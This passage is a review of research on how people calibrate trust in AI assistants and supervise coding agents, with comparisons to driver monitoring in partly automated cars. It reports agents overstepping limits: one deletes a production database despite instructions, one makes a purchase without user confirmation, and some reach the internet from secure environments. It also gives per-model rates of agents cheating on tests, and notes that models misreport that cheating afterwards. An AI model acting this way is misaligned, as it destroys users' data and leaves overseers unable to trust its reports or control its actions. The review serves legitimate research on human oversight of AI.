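Suppose a reader gives half the answers a 90 percent chance of being correct, but only 60 percent of them are. She gives the other half a 60 percent chance, and 50 percent of them are correct. Her calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. In the experiment, readers' calibration error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

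The other measure was discrimination, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution. It measures how often a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, but readers' confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.60.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the text. Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident when the model gave no reasons. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Readers did, sensibly, trust an answer less when it began with "I am not sure".

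This suggests that a model's wording should match its confidence. To estimate the effect, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials in which wording and confidence matched. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. This simulation used existing data, so it doesn't show how people would respond to an assistant that always worked this way. The readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs to know, or be able to look up, a better one.

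In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found much weaker effects of tone. They showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about common health problems, five of them deliberately inaccurate. People tended to find the chatbot confident however it phrased its advice. Depending on the reply, 11 to 36 percent of people judged an inaccurate reply to be accurate, compared with 62 to 87 percent for an accurate one. People probably did better here than in the other experiments because they already knew something about heartburn and fever. But the replies differed in more than tone, and no clinician checked which were accurate, so this experiment is weaker evidence about tone than the one by Steyvers and colleagues.

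### Learning which assistant to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience how far to trust an assistant. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

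When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed helpful models 67 percent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 percent. Without this feedback, they followed helpful models 38 percent of the time and unhelpful ones 48 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Feedback protected people less when they were unsure of their answers. The first experiment ended with a question on which each student had reported little confidence. Even after seeing the model fail all four times, 61 percent adopted its answer, although only about 40 percent would have switched by chance. The students noticed that the model was often wrong, but rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely causes.

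In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to rate 15 predictions from an image classifier for skin cancer, without telling them the true diagnoses. The participants' judgements didn't become better calibrated with practice. A warning that blurring or rotating an image could change the prediction improved their ratings of individual cases but not of the system as a whole.

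People often get no better feedback in ordinary use. They tend to ask about things they don't know, and the results of bad career or financial advice may take years to appear.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People who doubt an answer can also choose not to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice, with 3,132 participants. They answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could leave any unanswered. Some had access to advice from the model Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all the questions wrong. The errors were the model's own, but the researchers had chosen the questions to provoke them.

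With no money at stake, people without the AI declined to answer 17 to 44 percent of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people with it declined 1 to 6 percent. Access to the AI reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Three of the experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. In one of these, payment led people with the AI to request advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They answered 16 percent of the questions correctly instead of 11 percent, and declined to answer 8 percent instead of 2 percent. They lost about 36 cents each, according to a rough calculation from the averages, compared with 3 cents for people without the AI.

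People were clearly right to rely less on the AI in these experiments, because its advice was so bad. But the experiments can't show whether payment made people more selective or just less willing to take any advice. A general reluctance to take advice would cost them money if the assistant were good.

### Insecure code

A wrong answer about code can let an attacker into a system. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks in which security mattered. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 could not. The researchers did not plant errors in the assistant's answers.

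People with the assistant wrote secure code less often than people without it on four of the five tasks. On the encryption task, 21 percent of those with the assistant wrote secure code, compared with 43 percent of those without it. Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did.

People who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less. On a task about restricting access to files, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 among those whose code was insecure. Trust may have led people to check the code less, or people who understand security may both trust the assistant less and write better code. The comparison group was very small, and the difference across all tasks was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.056).

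The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because Codex is obsolete. Assistants were already improving in those early years. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a replication study in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5 to 27.3 percent. It also cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which programmers writing C with an assistant introduced only 10 percent more security bugs than those without one.

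*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) tested 44 professional developers, each with and without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but nobody wrote a fully secure program, with or without it. Many didn't realise their code was insecure, although they knew the researchers would assess its security. So professionals can have the same false sense of security as students, but AI is not its only cause.

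The effect of an assistant also depends on what it replaces. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) cites a laboratory study of 54 Android developers, where those who used the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. An assistant that looks safe compared with Stack Overflow could therefore look dangerous compared with documentation or books.

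### Wrong medical advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians were given recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

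If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each. An assistant that was wrong in one case in 20 would then lower the average score by only 1.4 points, if physicians followed it no more readily than the one in the trial. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether a flawed assistant is worse than no assistant.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some received GPT-4's output, including its natural errors, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong in 20 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the format.

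Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning got 12 percentage points more cases right than those without AI, while the other two formats, a bare diagnosis and a ranked list, made no clear difference. But seeing the reasoning didn't help radiologists resist errors any more than seeing a bare diagnosis did. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, about 30 percent of radiologists' answers matched GPT-4's in each of these two groups, compared with 80 percent in the group that saw a ranked list. These figures come from at most seven wrong cases per format. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning also failed to protect them from misleading answers.

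Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent and 46 percent correctly.

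Specialists can do much better when they can check an answer. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5 percent of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. They usually caught these errors, and using the model with their oversight reduced errors overall.

### Good advice that people don't use

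In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK what they would do in medical situations such as a sudden severe headache. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the researchers planted no errors in the models' answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

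When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 35 percent of the time, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than that group at choosing what to do.

Some of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of all conversations, but in at least about half of those, the user didn't list one. Users also weren't good at dropping wrong suggestions. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34 percent were correct, compared with 39 percent of those users finally listed.

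Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored 76 percent, those without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than those without it. The scores don't show how often physicians rejected a correct diagnosis or how often they never asked the model for one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* identifies the model as GPT-4 and cites a later trial in which it modestly benefited physicians.

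Psychologists had already found both errors with simpler programs. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion in people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. In the newer experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants followed advice from language models 83 percent of the time and from human advisers 65 percent. The models' arguments may have been better, so this doesn't show that people prefer advice because it comes from a machine.

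Knowing that advice comes from a machine can lower experts' opinion of it. The physicians in the study by Shekar and colleagues rated GPT-3's answers lower than doctors' answers when they knew the sources, but about the same when they didn't. However, different physicians gave the two sets of ratings.

Which error people make depends largely on how confident they are in their own answer and whether they can check the advice. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who were more confident in their initial answers were harder to persuade. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that junior doctors and non-specialists more often agree with wrong AI output, and that people defer more when the output is harder to verify.

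The accuracy of the assistant matters too. Suppose that a person can't tell good advice from bad and follows a share *f* of it, and that a share *a* of the advice is correct. Then:

wrong advice followed = *f* × (1 − *a*)

correct advice rejected = (1 − *f*) × *a*

Suppose a user follows 80 percent of an assistant's advice and is equally likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. If the assistant is right 60 percent of the time, the user follows wrong advice on 32 percent of questions and rejects correct advice on 12 percent. If the assistant is right 95 percent of the time, these figures become 4 and 19 percent. The same rate of following advice can therefore look like overtrust with a poor assistant and undertrust with a good one. Rejecting correct advice does harm only when the user's own answer is worse.

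### Which results depend on older models

| Study | System | How often its advice was wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | GPT-3 | 44%, or half of the answers shown | Natural |
| Steyvers and colleagues | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o | 37–50% | Natural, on selected questions |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4 | 20–35% | Natural |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Working alone, 5% for conditions and 44% for what to do | Natural |
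| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | GPT-4o | 3 of 6 cases | Planted |
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | 0, 50 or 100% in the first four conversations | Planted |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Step 3.5 Flash | Nearly always | Natural, on questions chosen to cause them |
| Denecke and Gabarron | AI-written chatbot replies | 5 of 15 replies | Planted |

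Newer models make fewer errors, so the figures for how much people lose by following a model's answers are already out of date. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so someone who consulted one instead of saying "I don't know" would often have done better. The studies by Bean, Spitzer and Perry and their colleagues also measured the benefits and harms of using models that developers have since surpassed.

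The findings about how people judge text should hold for longer. A better model doesn't give readers the knowledge to spot its remaining errors, and they may still mistake a longer explanation for a more reliable one. They will also still need feedback to learn when it fails. These effects could grow or shrink as people become more familiar with AI.

Like the laboratory experiments on supervising automation, these experiments provide the least evidence about systems that rarely fail. Marcoccia and colleagues note that no one has tested whether people would as readily stop answering "I don't know" if the advice were usually correct.

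## Evidence on people supervising AI agents

Someone who asks an AI assistant a question has one answer to judge, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. It may read files, run commands and edit code, often while its user does something else. The user can approve each step in advance, watch and interrupt, or inspect the finished work.

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing serious damage (the numbers are invented). There is an 18 percent chance that at least one step does damage. If the user spends ten seconds on every approval request, she will spend almost three hours, on average, for each dangerous request she sees. Inspecting only the finished work takes less time, but by then she can't stop the agent from deleting a file, and she has to judge work she neither did nor followed.

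Most of the evidence comes from programming. Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and researchers can run a program to find out whether it works.

### Code that passes the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without much checking. One said that agents such as OpenAI's Codex keep trying by themselves, so "you do not think". Another rarely looked at what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". Some had stopped checking on purpose because little was at stake. Others noticed they had stopped only when something went visibly wrong, such as a citation to an article that did not exist.

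The team then gave six short Python tasks each to 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of them intermediate programmers. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function directly into the file, and the participant could read it, edit it, test it or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before the participant could submit it, and the researchers warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functionality.

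The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, meaning the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, so it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. For example, one task was to total each member's charges and refunds, but the defective code ignored the refunds. A participant who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have seen a balance of $50 instead of zero.

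Participants left 43 of the 71 silent defects (61 percent) unfixed. In 34 of those 43 cases (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect (4.30 on average) than when they had not (4.12).

The researchers also traced how far each participant's checking had got.

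| What the participant did | Unfixed silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that the code did not have | 5 |
| Produced output that revealed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

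In 37 of the 43 cases, the participant did more than the task required, but most of this extra work could not have exposed the defect. Rerunning an example that contains no refund does not test refunds. Someone who counted only tests and questions would have judged most of these people careful, just as most of the Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle would have looked attentive on camera.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of the difference is time spent repairing the defect, so it may overstate how much slower checking helped. Participants also rated themselves as more thorough when they had fixed the defect (4.14 against 3.49), although finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

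People more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, though an experiment with 36 people could have missed a modest benefit. People who used agents regularly were clearly still not reliable supervisors.

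After the first three tasks, participants saw the results of their solutions. They then fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. They did extra checking about as often as before, but chose better where to do it. Their confidence barely changed, and it came closer to their actual success only because they succeeded more often. This improvement may not carry over to ordinary work, because participants also learned from the results that the tasks contained traps, as one of them remarked.

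A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. This resembles the first-failure effect, in which people check more after a failure and then relax. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 41 percent. Fading caution also can't fully explain a rate of 9 percent, because it should only have returned participants to about 39 percent, their rate for silent defects that came before the visible failure.

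This is one laboratory experiment with planted defects, and its average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 8 percent of the silent defects in one task and 75 percent in another. Four of the six tasks contained a defect, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be at work. One participant, however, found the tasks low-stakes and said they would check more in a serious one. Errors are harder to find in real projects, which are much larger, but programmers know their own projects better and often have colleagues who review the code.

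### What people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 they were accepting 97 percent, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

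A high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of overtrust. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor approves 99.9 percent of them. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more critically than single commands. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while they seldom have a reason to refuse a harmless command.

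To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session to about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so the danger was usually recognisable.

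Each tester saw a single dangerous request, which makes this experiment more like ordinary use than experiments that plant many failures per person. With over 1,000 testers, chance would shift the result by only about two percentage points in either direction. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. The decline over a session may partly reflect differences between people, since those who got through 50 requests may have read them least. Anthropic published the figures to promote a feature that replaces most approval requests with the automated check.

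Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. When users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent of these sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database. The figure was 2.4 percent for sessions that used the automated check. An AI model graded the harm, and users who chose the automated check may have been doing different work. The rates cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often such harm occurs overall.

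### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, by watching and stepping in.

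Interruptions could rise even if people supervised less. People who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Once they turn off approval requests, interrupting becomes the main way to stop it. The extra interruptions may therefore replace only some of the refusals they would have made.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had enough help to continue alone. If these shares are the same at every level of experience, new users interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 1.6 percent of turns and experienced users in about 2.9 percent.

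Anthropic acknowledges other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and new users approve more actions partly because that was the default setting. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it. The data are good evidence that people change how they supervise, but they don't measure what share of the agent's errors people catch. Researchers could measure that by planting the same errors in sessions with and without approvals.

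Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which also uses data from Claude Code, counts supervision as low when a person is active for no more than 30 percent of a turn. Supervision was low in 9 percent of ordinary turns and 83 percent of the longest 0.1 percent. These figures don't necessarily show that supervision disappears in long runs, because a turn ends when the user next does something, so a long turn is almost by definition one in which the user did not intervene.

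Low activity can also mean that a supervisor is reading carefully. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 62 percent of the time not typing when they fixed a silent defect, and 43 percent when they didn't. A measure based on typing could therefore classify some of the best supervisors as uninvolved.

Anthropic's study also includes agents that other companies build on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. The true shares are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It classified 0.8 percent of actions as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 200 actions would take one or two irreversible ones on average.

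Some users may give agents too little freedom. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people grant them. That may be right, but interventions would also fall as the agent improved if staff were adjusting their trust correctly.

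### When agents went beyond their instructions

In 2025 an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data behind a working service, despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, along with an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator, which bypassed the user confirmation step. Whoever wrote the instructions for Replit's assistant presumably believed it would obey them. Operator's user could reasonably have expected the agent to ask before spending money.

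An agent can also do damage when nobody has forbidden anything. In one example adapted from Anthropic's log of such incidents among its own staff, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent moved to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Both users seem to have thought their request was clear, and the agent guessed instead of asking.

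Developers have misjudged their own precautions too. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies.

In all these cases, people misjudged what the agent might do, which is separate from how well it writes code or finds a product. An agent can complete hundreds of tasks well without encountering a situation where it would delete the wrong thing.

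Many such incidents have been reported, but nobody knows how common they are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI model classified 622 as involving destructive actions and rated the harm in 121 of the 3,607 as severe. The reports are unverified and don't include the number of tasks that went well.

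### How reliable agents are

To judge whether people trust agents too much, researchers also need to know how the agents perform. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each did 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. The researchers ran every task five times to find out whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. For each task they calculated

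consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and then averaged the results. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. An agent that succeeds in three of the five scores only 0.04.

An agent's consistency determines how much its supervisor can learn from experience. Suppose that two agents each succeed half the time. One always solves the same half of the tasks, so its user can learn which tasks to give it. The other has an even chance on every task, so an earlier success doesn't help predict whether it will do the same task correctly again. Even an attentive user of the second agent can't develop trust with good resolution from its results.

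Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Many models were also sensitive to harmless rewording of the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. But on the general assistant tasks, it was no better than older models' at distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones, so a user could not rely on it to decide what to check.

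The comparison with accuracy depends partly on how consistency is calculated. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now succeeds four times in five, its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, although it has become much more useful. The study also covers only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and developers have since released stronger models.

Safety did improve in the customer-service tasks, where the newest models broke far fewer rules and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

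Another measure is how often agents cheat, meaning they pass a test or reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), and for Claude and Grok from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

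| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so a user who has had good results with one can't safely expect them from another. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A user who saw only the free space would have thought the job was done.

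The scenarios test for cheating, and ordinary tasks may offer fewer opportunities for it, so these percentages aren't rates of cheating in everyday use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested older models on cybersecurity tasks and found different rates, with cheating in 9.1 percent of runs for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

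Users can't rely on an agent to report its own cheating. When AISI asked models about their behaviour afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. A step-by-step record would be better evidence, but it is often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that of 24 systems that automate research, only 38 percent came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

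Passing tests can also be misleading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated in the first round. One programmer in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues ran the test cases and the required checks and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". That assumption is reasonable only if the agent is trying to meet the requirements rather than just pass the tests.

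Differences between models matter more than differences in supervision. If people missed 61 percent of cheating, the same share as for the silent defects, and models cheated as often as in Gray Swan's scenarios, about five cases per 1,000 tasks would go unnoticed with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 380 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. People would probably check Astra less because it rarely gives them a reason to, but even if they missed every case, only eight would go unnoticed.

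## Trials of ways to align trust with actual safety

When designers can't make a system more reliable, they can try to change how people supervise it. Researchers have tested ways to hold people's attention, tell them more about the system, make them think before accepting its output, and give them practice with its failures. A few have built systems that estimate the user's trust and respond to it.

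### What researchers count as success

A remedy should lead people to rely on a system when it is right and step in when it is wrong. Most trials don't measure whether people do this. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on matching trust to a system's capability, excluding studies that only tried to raise or lower trust. Even among these papers, only 18 (19 percent) compared what people did with what they should have done.

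One of the 18 was by Jensen and colleagues, who asked people to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images and rewarded them for speed and accuracy. People could check an image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. Because the researchers had set the aid's reliability, they could work out how many images a person should delegate and whether they delegated too many or too few. This measure is imperfect because someone may delegate too much to save effort without trusting the aid.

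In most of the other papers, the only test was whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Suppose one system is right 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and people expect 95 and 85 percent. They pass this test, although they overestimate both systems, the worse one by 25 points. Some papers used correlations, which have a similar weakness. If everyone overestimates every system by 20 points, trust still correlates perfectly with capability.

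None of the studies took place in the field, and only two papers concerned medicine. Many used students or online volunteers for jobs that experts normally do, such as screening luggage. Better calibration, as reported in this literature, usually means that people in a laboratory became better at ranking systems.

### Rules for watching the driver

The BlueCruise crashes showed that a camera that tracks a driver's eyes can still miss distraction. Whether the system catches it depends largely on the rules for issuing an alert. According to the NTSB, the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates cars for buyers, has stricter rules for its top ratings than Ford used.

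| | Euro NCAP's requirement | BlueCruise in the cars that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 3 seconds | Alert after 5 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Detect a total of 10 seconds within 30 | Not counted |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Detect it | Could not detect it |

A driver could satisfy BlueCruise while looking away 96 percent of the time. Euro NCAP's rules leave a smaller loophole. If a two-second look at the road resets the count, a driver who repeatedly looks away for 2.9 seconds and then back for two gets no alert and spends 59 percent of the time looking away. Each look at the road is also ten times as long as with BlueCruise, so the driver is much more likely to notice a stopped car.

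Euro NCAP's rules would have produced earlier alerts in San Antonio, where the driver twice looked away for at least five seconds in the half-minute before the crash. But the earlier alerts might not have saved anyone, since he had already received two in that time and went back to the screen after both.

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but European Union law has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The United States has no such standard. In its 2026 report, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require every new Level 2 car to have driver monitoring that adds up short glances and distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone.

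IIHS rates the safeguards of partly automated systems. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), one of 14 systems was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* page lists the same 14. These are some of them:

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Shared steering | Keeps safety features on |
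|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Good | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Good | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot (2023 version) | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The overall rating is a poor guide to how well a car monitors its driver. BlueCruise scored better than Lexus Teammate on monitoring but did badly overall, partly because drivers could use it with automatic emergency braking switched off. Even monitoring rated "acceptable" let 0.2-second glances restart the count. IIHS rates designs, some of which have changed since 2023, and has not shown that cars with better ratings crash less.

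"Shared steering" in the table means that the driver can steer a little without the system resisting or switching off. The NTSB cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), who found that a system that yields more easily stays in its lane less precisely but keeps drivers more engaged, because they can feel that it is imperfect. This remedy works only while drivers have their hands on the wheel.

### What drivers do with alerts

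*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) gives fuller results from the month-long Autopilot study, in which 14 new users received 3,858 attention reminders over 1,233 trips. Each reminder began with a flashing light. If the driver didn't turn the wheel slightly, Autopilot sounded one tone, then two, then a continuous tone while it slowed the car. It then locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip. There were 16 lockouts, or about one in every 77 trips.

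The drivers learned to respond faster, so fewer alerts escalated in the second half of the month. But they also spent more time looking away and doing other things, and set off more first reminders. They seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road before anything unpleasant happened. A shorter limit might therefore produce shorter lapses. Mueller and colleagues suggest this too, arguing that strong safeguards could shape safer habits. That is plausible, but everyone in the study had the same alerts, so the study can't show how the drivers would have behaved with stricter ones or none.

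Alerts work only if people leave them on. Subaru's DriverFocus uses a camera to watch for distraction and drowsiness, even when a person is driving by hand. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a survey of 3,475 owners, of whom 87 percent had the system on for most or all of their drives and 70 percent wanted it again. Only 4 percent had turned it off in their settings, most often because they got too many alerts. Cox and colleagues point out that the drivers who turned it off may be the ones who would benefit most.

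Many owners said they had received alerts when they weren't distracted. When asked what they had been doing, 37 percent of these owners mentioned looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls. That is distraction by most definitions, and it is what the San Antonio driver was doing. Some of the alerts that owners considered false were therefore correct.

### Whether monitoring prevents crashes

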